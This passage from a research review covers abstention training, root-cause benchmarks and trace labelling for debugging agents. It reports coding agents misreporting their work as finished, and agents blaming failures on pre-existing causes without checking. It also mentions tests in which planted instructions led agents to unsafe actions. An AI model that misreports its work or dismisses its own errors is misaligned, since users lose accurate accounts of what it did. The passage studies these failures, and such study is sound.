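| Qwen, untrained | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Qwen, prompt to check for gaps | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

After training, both models abstained in over 99% of the cases where they mentioned a gap. The required format makes this almost automatic, so the overall abstention rate is more informative. Qwen identified no more gaps after training than with the prompt, and still missed 27% of them. Training also reduced the share of complete questions the models attempted, from 100% to 92.4% for DeepSeek and 94.7% for Qwen.

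Tsvilodub and colleagues instead penalised reasoning that continues after the model has noticed a gap. If the reasoning has n sentences and the first mention of missing information is in sentence k, the reward in their September 2026 paper is

r = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n

where a is 1 for a correct answer or correct abstention and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model notices the gap in sentence 20, continues to sentence 100 and then abstains. It earns 0.6. If it stops at sentence 25, it earns 0.9.

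They compared this with rewarding correctness alone and with adding a length penalty. The table gives AbstentionBench averages for models with about 4 billion parameters, excluding subjective questions and questions with false premises.

| Training | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 72% |
| Penalty for continuing after noticing a gap | 77% | 72% |
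| Correctness only | 85% | 69% |
| Correctness and a length penalty | 84% | 64% |

The new reward produced the smallest rise in abstention, but it was the only one that didn't reduce performance on answerable questions. It also scores an unsupported answer lower when the model's reasoning mentions a gap in the information. Such an answer gets 0.1 if the mention comes in sentence 20 of 100, and 0.5 if the reasoning never mentions the gap. Anyone who wants to use the written reasoning as evidence should check that training hasn't made such mentions rarer.

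Tsvilodub and colleagues stopped Qwen3-4B's reasoning when a probe predicted that a question was unanswerable. With this method, the model abstained on 33% of answerable questions, compared with 18% after training with their reward, and it did no better on unanswerable ones.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) used a reward that doesn't require anyone to label questions as unanswerable. Like the rule Moon tested, it gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and an amount c for an abstention, so c sets how sure the model should be before it answers.

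With ordinary training methods, this reward can produce a model that always abstains. Once almost every attempt is an abstention, there are too few correct answers to learn from. Arora and colleagues therefore maximised

(1 − c) log P(correct) + c log P(not wrong)

The first logarithm falls steeply as correct answers become rare, which maintains the incentive to solve problems. One model was trained with several values of c, each paired with an instruction to be more or less cautious.

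On AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction cut Qwen3-4B's wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%. Correct answers also fell by 3.1 percentage points, a relatively large loss because the model had answered at most about 21% correctly before.

Although the training used only mathematics, caution carried over to AbstentionBench. Arora and colleagues measured abstention with an F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains with the share of its abstentions that are justified. The score rose from 0.472 with a mild instruction to 0.677 with the most cautious one. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because 45% of the questions were unanswerable and a model that always abstained would score about 0.62 on the pooled questions. Abstaining on an answerable question because it is too hard also counts as a mistake on AbstentionBench,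 although this reward teaches the model to do that.

A team could use the same reward for debugging, because calculating it requires only the true cause of each past failure. The model would learn when naming a cause is worth the risk, but it wouldn't necessarily learn to distinguish being unsure which of two visible causes is right from being unsure because the cause may lie outside the log.

### From missing facts to missing causes

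Most questions in these studies lack a fact that the answer requires, such as the number of slices in the pizza. Anyone who tries to solve the pizza problem gets stuck, but a reader of the coding agent's log doesn't, because the edit seems to explain the failure. Gu and colleagues included medical diagnosis questions with missing patient details, but their main results combine these with the other question sets.

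Answerability also differs from the outside probability, as two of the control records proposed earlier for Zhu and Pu's test show. In the first, the wrong label could have come only from planning or memory, so the outside probability is zero, but the question is unanswerable because the record doesn't show which of the two it was. In the second, every component handled the right label, so the answer "not in this record" is well supported. A probe for answerability would flag the first record and pass the second, but someone looking for outside causes needs the opposite.

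A better experiment would vary the outside probability while keeping answerability the same. For example, the evidence in two prompts could support these probabilities:

| | Planning | Memory | Not in this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Second prompt | 50% | 10% | 40% |

Neither prompt contains enough information to determine the cause, and the most likely answer has the same probability in both. A probe that detects only unanswerable questions or low confidence would give them the same score. Researchers should train the new probe to predict the correct probability that the cause lies outside the observation window, rather than the actual cause in each run, because runs with identical text produce identical activations.

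The probe must do more than pick up a number from the prompt. In the earlier example, outside causes accounted for 30% of past failures, and a slow lookup raised their probability to 56%. If they had accounted for 72% instead, their probability after a normal lookup would also be 56%. The probe should give both prompts the same score. It should also work on a different kind of failure, such as a coding agent's broken test.

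The researchers could then add the activity that the probe detects and ask the model for its probabilities again. Suppose it starts with 47% for planning, 35% for memory and 18% for an outside cause. If the added activity represents an outside cause and raises its probability to 40%, planning and memory should fall to about 34% and 26%, which keeps the ratio between them. If the model instead gives no probabilities, the activity probably controls whether it abstains.

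Researchers could apply the probe to logs of resolved failures, without giving the model any frequencies, to test whether the model represents outside causes by default. If it does, the probe's scores should be higher for the kinds of failure that engineers more often traced to causes outside the log.

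## Unseen causes in real debugging records

To judge the probabilities a model assigns to outside causes in real failures, a tester needs to know how often real records leave out the cause. Two studies from 2026, one of coding-agent sessions and one of flaky tests, come close to measuring this. Both count failures that a reader couldn't explain from the record, but only some of those failures had outside causes.

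### Failures that readers couldn't explain

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on 1,639 software projects. It found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In 26.85% of these, the conversation showed that something had gone wrong but not why. When the agent attempted the right task but wrote incorrect code, "cannot determine" made up 49.50% of the causes assigned. The share was 48.17% when the agent misreported its own work, for example by saying that a broken feature was finished.

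GPT-5.4 produced these labels in three passes. It first read each session and recorded every episode, with quotations. It then discarded any record that its quotations did not support. Finally, it assigned causes from a list that two researchers had developed by reading samples. When those researchers labelled 100 episodes by hand, they chose exactly the same causes 65% of the time, and the model matched their agreed labels 72% of the time, so the 26.85% is a rough figure.

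It also doesn't measure how often causes lie outside the log. The listed causes mostly describe the agent's conduct, such as acting before it had read enough of the project. If an agent writes wrong code for no visible reason, the cause may be in a project file that the log doesn't include or in the model itself, and "Cannot determine" covers both. Some causes may have been in the original log, because the researchers cut the middle out of long agent turns before the first pass, keeping as few as 500 characters per turn in the longest sessions.

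Other features of the study could make the figure too low. When a developer quietly fixes a small coding error, the episode isn't counted, and the cause was most often unclear for coding errors. Some episodes with a named cause may also have had an outside cause that nobody suspected.

Tang and colleagues inspected 100 records from the model's first pass and found that it repeatedly labeled the agent at fault based on context absent from the log, such as project files that the log didn't reproduce, even though its instructions required evidence. It also flagged conduct as improper when the developer hadn't complained. The second pass discarded 46% of the 29,896 original records for these and other reasons, and two experts judged 93% of a sample of the rest to be genuine. Anyone who uses a model to label debugging records needs a similar check, or the labels will repeat the error that the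 test is supposed to detect.

Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?*, studied test failures that a code change can't explain. They searched the logs of automated test runs on GitHub for end-to-end tests, which exercise a whole application, and found 86 that had both passed and failed on the same version of the code. One researcher read each test's code and the logs of a failing and a passing run, then assigned a cause, or "unknown" if naming one would have required speculation.

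| Cause assigned | Tests |
|---|---|
| Network or external service | 23 |
| Environment or configuration | 7 |
| Leftover resources or data | 5 |
| Not waiting for an operation to finish | 1 |
| Unknown | 50 |

The code and log together gave a cause for 36 of the 86 tests, or 42%. One test failed because the website it visited was temporarily unavailable. The test's code contains no sign of this, but the log recorded the error. The unavailable website is an outside cause for an agent that has read only the code, but it becomes a visible cause once the agent reads the log, even though the problem arose outside the program.

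The example also shows that the label depends on how far back the question goes. A developer can decide from the log whether to change the code, but the website's operator can't learn from it why the site was down.

Gültekin and colleagues call 42% a lower bound and don't claim that the other 50 failures are impossible to diagnose from the same material. A second reader might have found clues that the first one missed. The unknown cases may include failures whose logs fit several causes and failures whose causes left no log entry. The sample is small, and two projects supplied 15 of the 23 network cases, so another set of projects could give quite a different percentage.

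A better estimate would start from failures whose causes are known independently of the record. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected such cases from eight public collections of cloud-service failures, many of which engineers had caused on purpose. They screened 542 cases and excluded 56, about 10%, because neither a language model nor an automatic check could find any evidence of the fault in the recorded data. This is closer to a rate of outside causes than either of the other figures. But some of the deliberate faults may have had no effect, and researchers built these collections for diagnosis, so their records are probably more complete than an ordinary log.

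### Benchmarks that require an answer from the record

Bi and colleagues removed those cases before testing any models, along with cases in which the faulty component was missing from the data. That is reasonable for comparing diagnostic methods, since no method could solve these cases except by luck, but it means the test can't show whether a model recognises an outside cause.

The rest of their format has the same effect. Each method receives an inventory of services and machines and returns a ranked list of suspects from it. A method scores zero on a case it leaves unanswered, so a guess never scores worse than abstaining. The best method in their comparison, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, ranked a true cause first in 77% of cases, but that figure excludes failures that the screening removed.

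In benchmarks of failed agent runs, the task is to identify a step instead of a component. For Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of runs by teams of agents, the task is to identify which agent was responsible and at which step. According to *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), Who&When defines a step as decisive if the run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step and everything after it gone correctly. The answer is the earliest such step. *TRAJDEBUG* uses the same definition for its own benchmark of 486 failed runs.

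The failed database test doesn't fit this definition well. If another process changed the data, the agent's edit was not a mistake. But the agent could have run the test on a private copy of the database, where it would have passed. An annotator could therefore name the test run as the decisive step, which would help prevent the next failure but wouldn't identify the cause of this one.

Some benchmarks have a category for failures in the environment. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) has the judge identify the first failure from which the agent never recovered. One of its nine categories is "system failure", such as a service that the agent can't reach, and it applies to 8 of the 170 runs. The category requires an explicit connection error in the trace, so it would miss a process that silently changes data. Even for a system failure, the answer is still a step, the call that met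 the error. The judge, which is a model, may also answer "inconclusive", but is told to do so sparingly.

Even when the right category is available, evidence about the agent's conduct can mislead the judge. In one run that Barke and colleagues describe, a query failed because of a fault in the service it was sent to. Their system had mostly checked whether the agent chose and wrote the query correctly, and the results pointed the judge towards the wrong kind of failure.

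Qi and colleagues include "environment anomaly" as a category in their diagnostic method, but their human annotators couldn't choose it. Annotators had to find a step with an explicit mistake, supported by evidence in the run. The researchers also dropped 24 of 110 coding runs because no two of the three annotators had picked the same step. In some of those runs, the record may not have been enough to determine the cause, and a test of abstention would need to keep such runs.

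Asking for a single step is useful because failed runs contain many errors that don't matter, and annotators have to decide which one did. In 50 such runs, Qi and colleagues counted 381 errors. Only 50 were decisive, and the agents later repaired 62% of the others. A program can also score a single-step answer exactly, and a developer can see from it where to intervene. When an agent repeated the failed tasks with advice based on diagnoses from the researchers' system, its average success rate rose from 78% to 89%. Requiring quoted evidence also discourages invented diagnoses. Without it, annotators could call any difficult case "outside the record".

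An "outside the record" label would therefore need its own standard of evidence:

- Someone must establish the cause from a source that the model didn't have, such as the database's own history or the notes of an engineer who caused the fault on purpose.
- The label can't require a step number.
- Annotators need a separate label for records that fit several causes, so that they don't use "outside" to mean "unclear".
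- The benchmark has to include failures whose cause is missing from the data, and mix them with failures whose cause is present, so that always answering "outside" scores badly.

TelemetrySuffBench meets the third requirement, but its true origin is always on the list of candidates.

### Checking whether the evidence was there

If a model names the wrong cause, a tester needs to know whether the record contained enough evidence to identify the right one. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* describes an audit that checks for this evidence in OpenRCA, a benchmark of cloud-service failures in which an agent must identify one or more of the faulty component, the type of fault and the time it began.

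After the first agent answered, a second agent received the correct answer and tried to build a chain of evidence leading to it. The first agent's error counted as a "reasoning gap" if the second agent succeeded, and as "data ambiguity" if no available source contained the necessary signal.

In 69 of 70 cases, the faulty component had at least one abnormal reading in the data, and in 65 it had one within a minute of the fault's start. The first agent answered only 12 of the 70 cases completely correctly. Missing data may explain more of its errors than these counts suggest, because an abnormal reading may not distinguish the faulty component from others that were also behaving strangely. An auditor who knows the answer can also find a convincing chain of evidence that nobody would have picked out beforehand. For example, an auditor told that another process changed the database might notice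 that the failed test ran slightly slowly and cite this as a clue. The paper therefore treats the 69 and 65 as upper bounds and its count of ambiguous cases as a lower bound. Two engineers largely agreed with the audit's labels on a small sample, but they had also seen the answers.

The same paper has stronger evidence that some of the records were sufficient. A language model turned the audits from one group of servers into rules about how different faults appear in the data. The agent then used these rules to diagnose failures on a second group of servers, with the same evidence as before. Completely correct answers rose from 11 to 28 out of 78. The rules contained no information about the new failures, so the agent had probably lacked the knowledge to interpret the evidence in many of those 17 additional cases.

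A tester could make the auditor harder to fool by presenting two possible causes, one true and one false, without saying which is which. If the auditor can build an equally good chain for both, the record doesn't determine the cause. For a log that contains only an edit and a failed test, the auditor should be able to build equally good chains for "the edit" and "another process".

The auditor also has to check what the agent read. Bi and colleagues describe a case in which an online shop's inventory service stopped receiving requests. The inventory service reported no errors, but the shopping-cart service's logs filled up with refused connections to it. One agent followed a fixed procedure that did not include reading the logs, and it blamed the cart service. The decisive evidence existed but was outside that agent's observation window. A different reading procedure would fix this, but finding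 a cause that left no entry anywhere requires new data.

### Blaming something else without checking

Agents also make the opposite error of blaming a failure on something outside their own work without evidence. In *FEATUREARC* (October 2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues had ten coding agents develop software features in stages. Each agent built on its own earlier code and never learned whether it had passed the hidden tests at the end of a stage.

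In 367 stages, the last test that the agent itself ran failed. In 321 of these (87%), the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. An agent can check this by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage. The researchers sorted the claims into those supported by such a check, those unverified, and those contradicted by the record of the run. They report that agents had made the check in 23 of the 321 cases (about 7%), but don't say how many of the other 298 claims were unverified and how many were contradicted.

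The result therefore shows that agents rarely checked, but not how often they were wrong. Some of the claims were probably true. Of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, 166 (about 45%) passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour. The agent made such a claim in 321 of the 367 stages. Even if the other 46 all passed, so did at least 120 of the 321. In those stages, the failing test may have been irrelevant or may itself have contained a mistake. Similarly, even if the other 46 all failed, so did at least 155 of the 321, though not necessarily because of the problem that the agent had dismissed.

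"Pre-existing" is also ambiguous when an agent builds on its own code. Defects from earlier stages contributed to 73% of the failures in later ones, and in 95% of stages that followed a failed stage, the agent never noticed the earlier error. A test might fail at the start of the third stage because of something the agent wrote in the first. The check would support the claim that the failure was pre-existing, but the agent would still be responsible for it. If the agent's earlier edit is in the log it has read, the cause is also visible. To show that a failure predates all of its work, the agent has to run the test on the code from before its first edit.

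Tang and colleagues describe a similar problem in ordinary use, where agents treated build failures specific to one file as problems with a cache (a store of temporary copies). In episodes where an agent misdiagnosed the project, the most common cause was acting before gathering enough information. Acting too early can therefore lead an agent to wrongly blame the environment as well as the latest edit. Training a model to mention outside causes more often would make it wrongly blame the edit less often but the environment more often, unless it also learned to check.

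### How to label a trace

A tester can avoid most of these problems by recording what the trace supports separately from what the cause turned out to be. The procedure has six steps.

1. **Fix the question and the window.** Write down which failure needs explaining, and save exactly what the model had read when it answered.
2. **List the candidates.** Include every recorded event that could have produced the failure, and add outside causes known from similar incidents.
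3. **Compare each candidate with the trace.** Quote the entries that support or contradict it, and note what the trace would look like if it were the cause.
4. **Choose a label using only the trace.** Use "visible cause" if the evidence singles out a recorded event, "outside cause" if it rules out every recorded event as the explanation, and "undetermined" if two or more candidates remain.
5. **Name the missing observation.** Say what further evidence would decide the matter, and what each possible result would mean.
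6. **Look for that evidence.** If it settles the question, record the established cause next to the original label, and leave the label unchanged.

Two people should do the first five steps independently, and the tester should keep the cases they disagree on. If a labeller chooses "undetermined" but can't name an observation that would help, someone else should read the trace again, because the labeller may have missed something.

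In the database example, a test that passed earlier now fails, and the window contains an edit and the failure. The edit could have caused the failure, but so could another process changing the shared database, which the team has seen happen before. Both explanations fit the log, so the label is "undetermined". The missing observation is the database's history between the last successful run and the failed one.

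If the history shows that another process deleted a row the test needs, the outside cause becomes much more likely, but the edit could also be faulty. The labeller therefore also needs to know whether the test passes when the edited code runs against a clean copy of the database. If it passes, the other process is the established cause. If it fails, the edit is also at fault, and the tester applies the team's rule for failures with two causes. If the history instead shows no change to any data the test uses, this outside cause is ruled out and the edit becomes more likely, though a full disk or a network fault remains possible.

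Small differences in the log change the label:

| What the log shows | Label | Missing observation |
|---|---|---|
| The edit, and an error message quoting a typing error in the edited line | Visible cause | None |
| The edit and the failure | Undetermined: the edit or something outside the log | The database's history since the last successful run |
| The edit, and another process writing unknown data to the database | Undetermined: the edit or the write | What the process wrote |
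| The edited code passing the test, then failing because a database row has disappeared, with no recorded step that could have deleted it | Outside cause | Which process deleted the row, needed only for the repair |

The label applies only to the window the model had, so a tester who asks the agent again after it reads the database's history needs a new label.

Keeping the two entries apart also lets us judge an agent's explanation fairly. Suppose the other process was the established cause, but the agent has seen only the edit and the failure. That evidence supports neither "The edit broke the test", which is wrong, nor "This failure is unrelated to my edit", which is correct. An agent that gives the second answer after every failure will sometimes be right without having evidence for it. The evidence does support the answer "The log doesn't show whether the edit or something else caused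 this, and the database's history would help."

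## Looking for evidence beyond the record

An agent that knows which observation is missing can often get it. When the outside probability is high enough to justify investigating, the agent should start with the observation or experiment whose result would differ most between the visible cause and the alternatives. Rerunning the failed test on the same machine is a poor choice because, if the database is still altered, the test will fail whether the edit or the other process is to blame.

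### Choosing between two observations

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the edit caused the failure and a 30% chance that an outside cause did, ignoring failures with both causes. It can run the edited code on a fresh machine with a clean copy of the database, or reread the edit for mistakes. To compare these options, it has to predict how likely each result is under each cause. The predictions below are invented, and the last column follows from Bayes' theorem.

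| Observation | Result | Chance if the edit is at fault | Chance if the cause is outside | Outside probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean rerun | Test fails | 95% | 10% | 4% |
| Clean rerun | Test passes | 5% | 90% | 89% |
| Rereading | Something looks wrong | 80% | 60% | 24% |
| Rereading | Nothing looks wrong | 20% | 40% | 46% |

The 10% allows for outside causes that also exist on the fresh machine, such as a defect in the database software. The 60% is based on the assumption that an agent searching for a mistake will often find something suspicious in harmless code.

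One way to compare the two is by expected information gain, which *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) traces to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. The uncertainty in a probability p is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit at 50% and 0 at certainty. The gain is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after the result. The rerun fails with probability 0.695 and passes with probability 0.305, so its gain is

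H(0.30) − [0.695 × H(0.043) + 0.305 × H(0.885)] = 0.881 − 0.335 = 0.546 bits

The same calculation gives 0.030 bits for rereading, so the rerun is about 18 times as informative.

The value of information, which *Model Discovery Agent* credits to Howard (1966), measures how much a result improves the decision that follows. In the earlier example, searching beyond the log took 20 minutes, a wrong repair wasted 200, and the agent searched if the probability of an outside cause was above 10%. At 30%, it would search. Either result of rereading would leave the probability above 10%, so the agent would still search, and rereading has no value here. If the clean rerun fails, the agent can repair the edit at once, with an expected loss of about 9 minutes. If it passes, the agent searches. The rerun therefore lowers the expected loss from 20 minutes to about 12, before counting the rerun itself, so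 it is worthwhile if it takes less than about 8 minutes.

These figures apply to vague suspicions. Rereading would be far more useful if the error message quoted a line and the agent found a typo in it.

The clean rerun also tests for unlisted causes that are specific to the old machine. But a pass wouldn't show which cause was responsible, so the agent would still need the database's history.

Models don't reliably choose informative tests. In *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), agents tried to work out a hidden rule by proposing examples and learning which ones obeyed it. A proposal is most informative when it obeys half of the rules that are still possible. On average, the agents' proposals were less informative than random ones.

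Models' poor probability estimates may be part of the reason. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models results from published biology experiments and asked how likely a related hypothesis was. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one about three times in four, but their Brier scores were no better than if they had always answered 50%. The researchers also trained an open model with proper scoring rules, and it then chose experiments that yielded about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best frontier model's choices.

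That advantage may not extend to unfamiliar subjects. When Igoe and colleagues trained a version on two fields of biology and tested it on a third, its calibration carried over but its ability to rank hypotheses didn't. A debugging team would probably need to train a version on its own resolved failures.

### Repairing a system without finding the fault

An informative experiment helps only if the agent can interpret the result. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, November 2026) examined how well models choose informative experiments and interpret the results, using simulated networks of 20 genes. Three external signals act on each network, and three measurable traits depend on it. The researchers gave each network one hidden fault, either a signal that never switched off or a gene stuck at high or low activity. They invented all the names so that models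 couldn't rely on knowledge of real biology.

An agent could run up to 31 experiments. It could raise, lower or block genes, switch on signals, and observe the traits. It had to commit to a diagnosis before trying a repair. The table gives average scores on 20 systems of medium difficulty. Naming the right gene with the wrong type of fault earned half a point.

| Model | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|
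| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 20% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 10% |

Every model repaired faults more often than it diagnosed them correctly, though for the weakest models the difference could be due to chance. A repair can work without a correct diagnosis because changing another gene can compensate for the fault. Similarly, a coding agent could make a failed test pass by having the test recreate a missing database row, without learning what deleted the row.

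The researchers knew how each network was wired, so they could simulate every possible fault and every experiment. For 60 systems, they used these simulations to check whether the evidence could have identified the fault. The accuracy figures here exclude partial credit.

| Type of system | Number | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Only the true fault fits the first readings | 14 | 31% |
| Other faults fit too, but experiments can rule them out | 39 | 30% |
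| At least one other fault fits, and no experiment can rule it out | 7 | 12% |

Missing evidence therefore can't explain most of the errors. A lack of effort can't either, since sessions in which a model ran more experiments than usual were about as accurate as its shorter ones (26% against 29%).

In 43 systems, at least one experiment could distinguish the true fault from a rival. About 24% of the agents' experiments on these systems did so, compared with 19% for random choices. Still, 91% of sessions included at least one such experiment before the diagnosis, but only 30% of those sessions ended with the right answer. After the first such experiment, agents typically ran another 16.

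The 91% overstates how much the agents had to work with. In 15 of the 39 resolvable systems, no single experiment rules out every rival. The researchers also identified the discriminating experiments from the wiring, which the agents had to infer, so a result that is conclusive to someone who knows the wiring may have been ambiguous to the agents.

Agents were 71% accurate in sessions where they had pushed the faulty component both up and down, 4% accurate when they had pushed it in only one direction, and never accurate when they hadn't touched it. Testing in both directions may not cause success, because an agent that already suspects the right gene is more likely to test it thoroughly.

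### What the models could not work out

To locate the failure, Gogleva and colleagues gave the models evidence from recorded sessions and varied how much help came with it.

| What the model received | Accuracy across the seven models |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible faults, and the reading each fault predicts | 97–100% |
| A full log, two possible faults, and their predictions for every experiment | 88–100% |
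| A full log and two possible faults | 51–74% |
| A full log only | 37–77% |

When given the predictions, the models could find the decisive result in a long log and interpret it correctly. Without the predictions, accuracy fell for every model, in some cases to about the 50% expected from guessing. The main difficulty was therefore predicting what each fault would have produced. The results followed the same pattern with logs from a different model's sessions.

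The models had only 1,024 tokens for each answer to a full log, which left little room to reconstruct a network, and newer models might do better. But the result suggests that a tester should ask a debugging agent, before it runs an experiment, what the result would be under each possible cause. If the agent predicts that the clean rerun will fail in both cases, the tester can already see the mistake.

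The models were also poor at recognising uninformative results. In 43 cases, the two faults predicted almost the same reading. Even when given the predictions, models answered "undetermined" in only 30% to 53% of these cases, and usually chose whichever prediction was slightly closer. When they had a working hypothesis, they abandoned it in 5 to 13 of the 43. A coding agent with this habit might become more certain about the edit each time the test failed again on the same machine, although those failures would be almost no evidence about the cause.

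Each fault in this study was one of a few dozen possibilities that an agent could list from its instructions. The study therefore tests whether agents can use experiments to identify a cause that the record leaves undetermined, but not whether they would suspect a cause that nobody had mentioned.

Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, found a similar weakness with a test called Elenchos. It gives a model a formal system, such as the lambda calculus (a minimal language for defining and applying functions), and a second version whose rules may have changed. Models often detected a change but struggled to identify which rules were different, and when several changes interacted, they frequently found only some of the changes. Detecting a change still helps an agent estimate the probability of an outside cause, since it can suspect the environment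 before identifying what happened there, but a repair usually requires more information.

### First answers and short searches

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models change their answers as evidence arrives. Eight models read 50 cases about cyberattacks in four to six instalments and named the group responsible after each instalment. In 78.5% of the 400 episodes, the model gave the same name throughout. Only 7 episodes went from a wrong first answer to a correct last one, and 2 went from correct to wrong.

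This is weaker evidence of stubbornness than it seems. A model that can't identify the right group has no better answer to switch to, and one that becomes less certain may still rank the same group first. Salimi and colleagues didn't ask for probabilities, so they couldn't detect a drop in certainty. They also ran each episode only once, with the models' built-in reasoning switched off or set to its minimum.

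When models chose their own questions or tests, the share relevant to the correct answer fell as the episode went on, from 52% to 25% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 37% to 18% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Part of this decline is because harder cases last longer. On a set of cloud-service failures, the best model identified both the faulty component and the type of fault in only 10% of cases.

Doctors also have to decide what to ask for. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 difficult blood-cancer cases in three rounds. Models had to request test results one at a time before giving a diagnosis and a treatment plan. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, where several requested just one or two items. They often did not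 request genetic results that were important for choosing a treatment. Handler and colleagues found the same early commitment on fixed questions, but the models in this study could have asked for more information.

Models that obtained more of the information scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. Stronger models may be better at both tasks, so this doesn't establish that asking for more information would have raised a weak model's score. Of the first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 34% were fully correct by the third round. That figure is low partly because the last round required a more specific diagnosis. Some models recovered much more often, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in seven of eight cases.

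The clinical models left evidence uncollected, whereas the gene-network agents usually had some evidence but misread it. Jha and colleagues found that IT diagnosis agents also left evidence uncollected, but seldom ignored decisive evidence once they had fetched it. Restructuring the investigation to follow paths from symptoms to causes, without adding information, increased how often agents succeeded in most of their runs by 14% to 70%. Whether agents misread the evidence they have probably depends on how easy it is to interpret. A log entry may describe the fault in words, while a gene reading means little without a model of the network. A tester should therefore record both what an agent fetched and what it concluded from it.

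### Changing one thing and running again

Reading a finished trace can't separate a cause from something that merely accompanies it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, give an example from tests in which attackers planted malicious instructions for agents to find. About 85% of the resulting unsafe actions occurred in tasks where the instructions arrived in a response from an online service, but about 85% of the tasks delivered the instructions that way. The first figure may therefore reflect only how the tests' makers built them, rather than agents trusting such responses too much.

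Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a controlled test of claims that something in an agent's history caused its behaviour. The tester restores the agent's earlier state, changes only the suspected part of the history, and lets the same agent continue. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out that the results of rerunning the whole task are harder to interpret, because later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change.

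The tester also needs to continue from the restored state with nothing changed. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used 62 failed runs of agents that handled refunds and stock for a simulated online shop. When the researchers restored a random step, repeated the agent's own action and let the agent continue, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without this comparison, they could have credited a useless correction with those successes.

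Canale and Soulis asked 13 models to choose one step and replace its action, then subtracted the unchanged replay's success rate from the corrected replay's. Grok 4.7 had the largest gain, 51 points, but the differences between models were small enough to be due to chance. In one case, Gemini 3.8 Flash's correction succeeded in none of five continuations, while the unchanged replay succeeded in three. Only the comparison with the unchanged replay showed that the correction had made things worse.

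A correction can work without identifying the original cause, as in the gene networks, and Canale and Soulis don't claim otherwise. An experimenter has to vary causes independently to separate them. *CARE* (2026) does this for customer-service agents by changing the model, prompt and tools one at a time where feasible. It keeps the label "unknown" if these changes don't isolate the cause.

For the failed test, a team that saved the altered database can cross the two suspects, repeating each combination several times:

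| Edited code, clean database | Old code, altered database | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The edit |
| Passes | Fails | The change to the database |
| Fails | Fails | Either is enough alone, or both runs share another fault |
| Passes | Passes | The failure needs both, or depends on something else that has since changed |

The last row includes failures that need both causes, which the noisy-OR model couldn't describe.

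### When nobody knows what to vary

This method requires the programmer to have a possible cause in mind. A programmer who hasn't thought of the database won't prepare a clean copy of it, and restoring only the project's files would leave the altered data in place. The edited code would fail again, which could seem to confirm that the edit was at fault.

Even a careful snapshot can omit something that affects later behavior. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state five times, and the five copies always behaved identically to one another. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. After the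 researchers saved and restored that position, every copy matched the original.

The researchers exposed the omission by comparing the copies with the original run, and they didn't need to know beforehand what was missing. Comparing the copies with each other would never have exposed it, because they all shared it. A programmer can use the same approach by restoring everything the team knows how to save and running the test with nothing changed. If the test consistently passes where it originally failed, something outside the snapshot probably made the difference, and the probability of an outside cause should rise even though nobody can name it.

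If the restored test fails, the cause may be in the snapshot, or it may be outside the snapshot and still present. The programmer can replace large parts of the environment, such as the whole machine or the database software, and see whether the failure disappears. This can narrow down a cause that nobody has imagined, but only if it lies in a part that someone thinks to replace.

In the worked example, the outside probability was still about 4% after the test failed on a fresh machine. Repeating the test on more machines with the same setup wouldn't reduce it, because the remaining causes would make the test fail on all of them.
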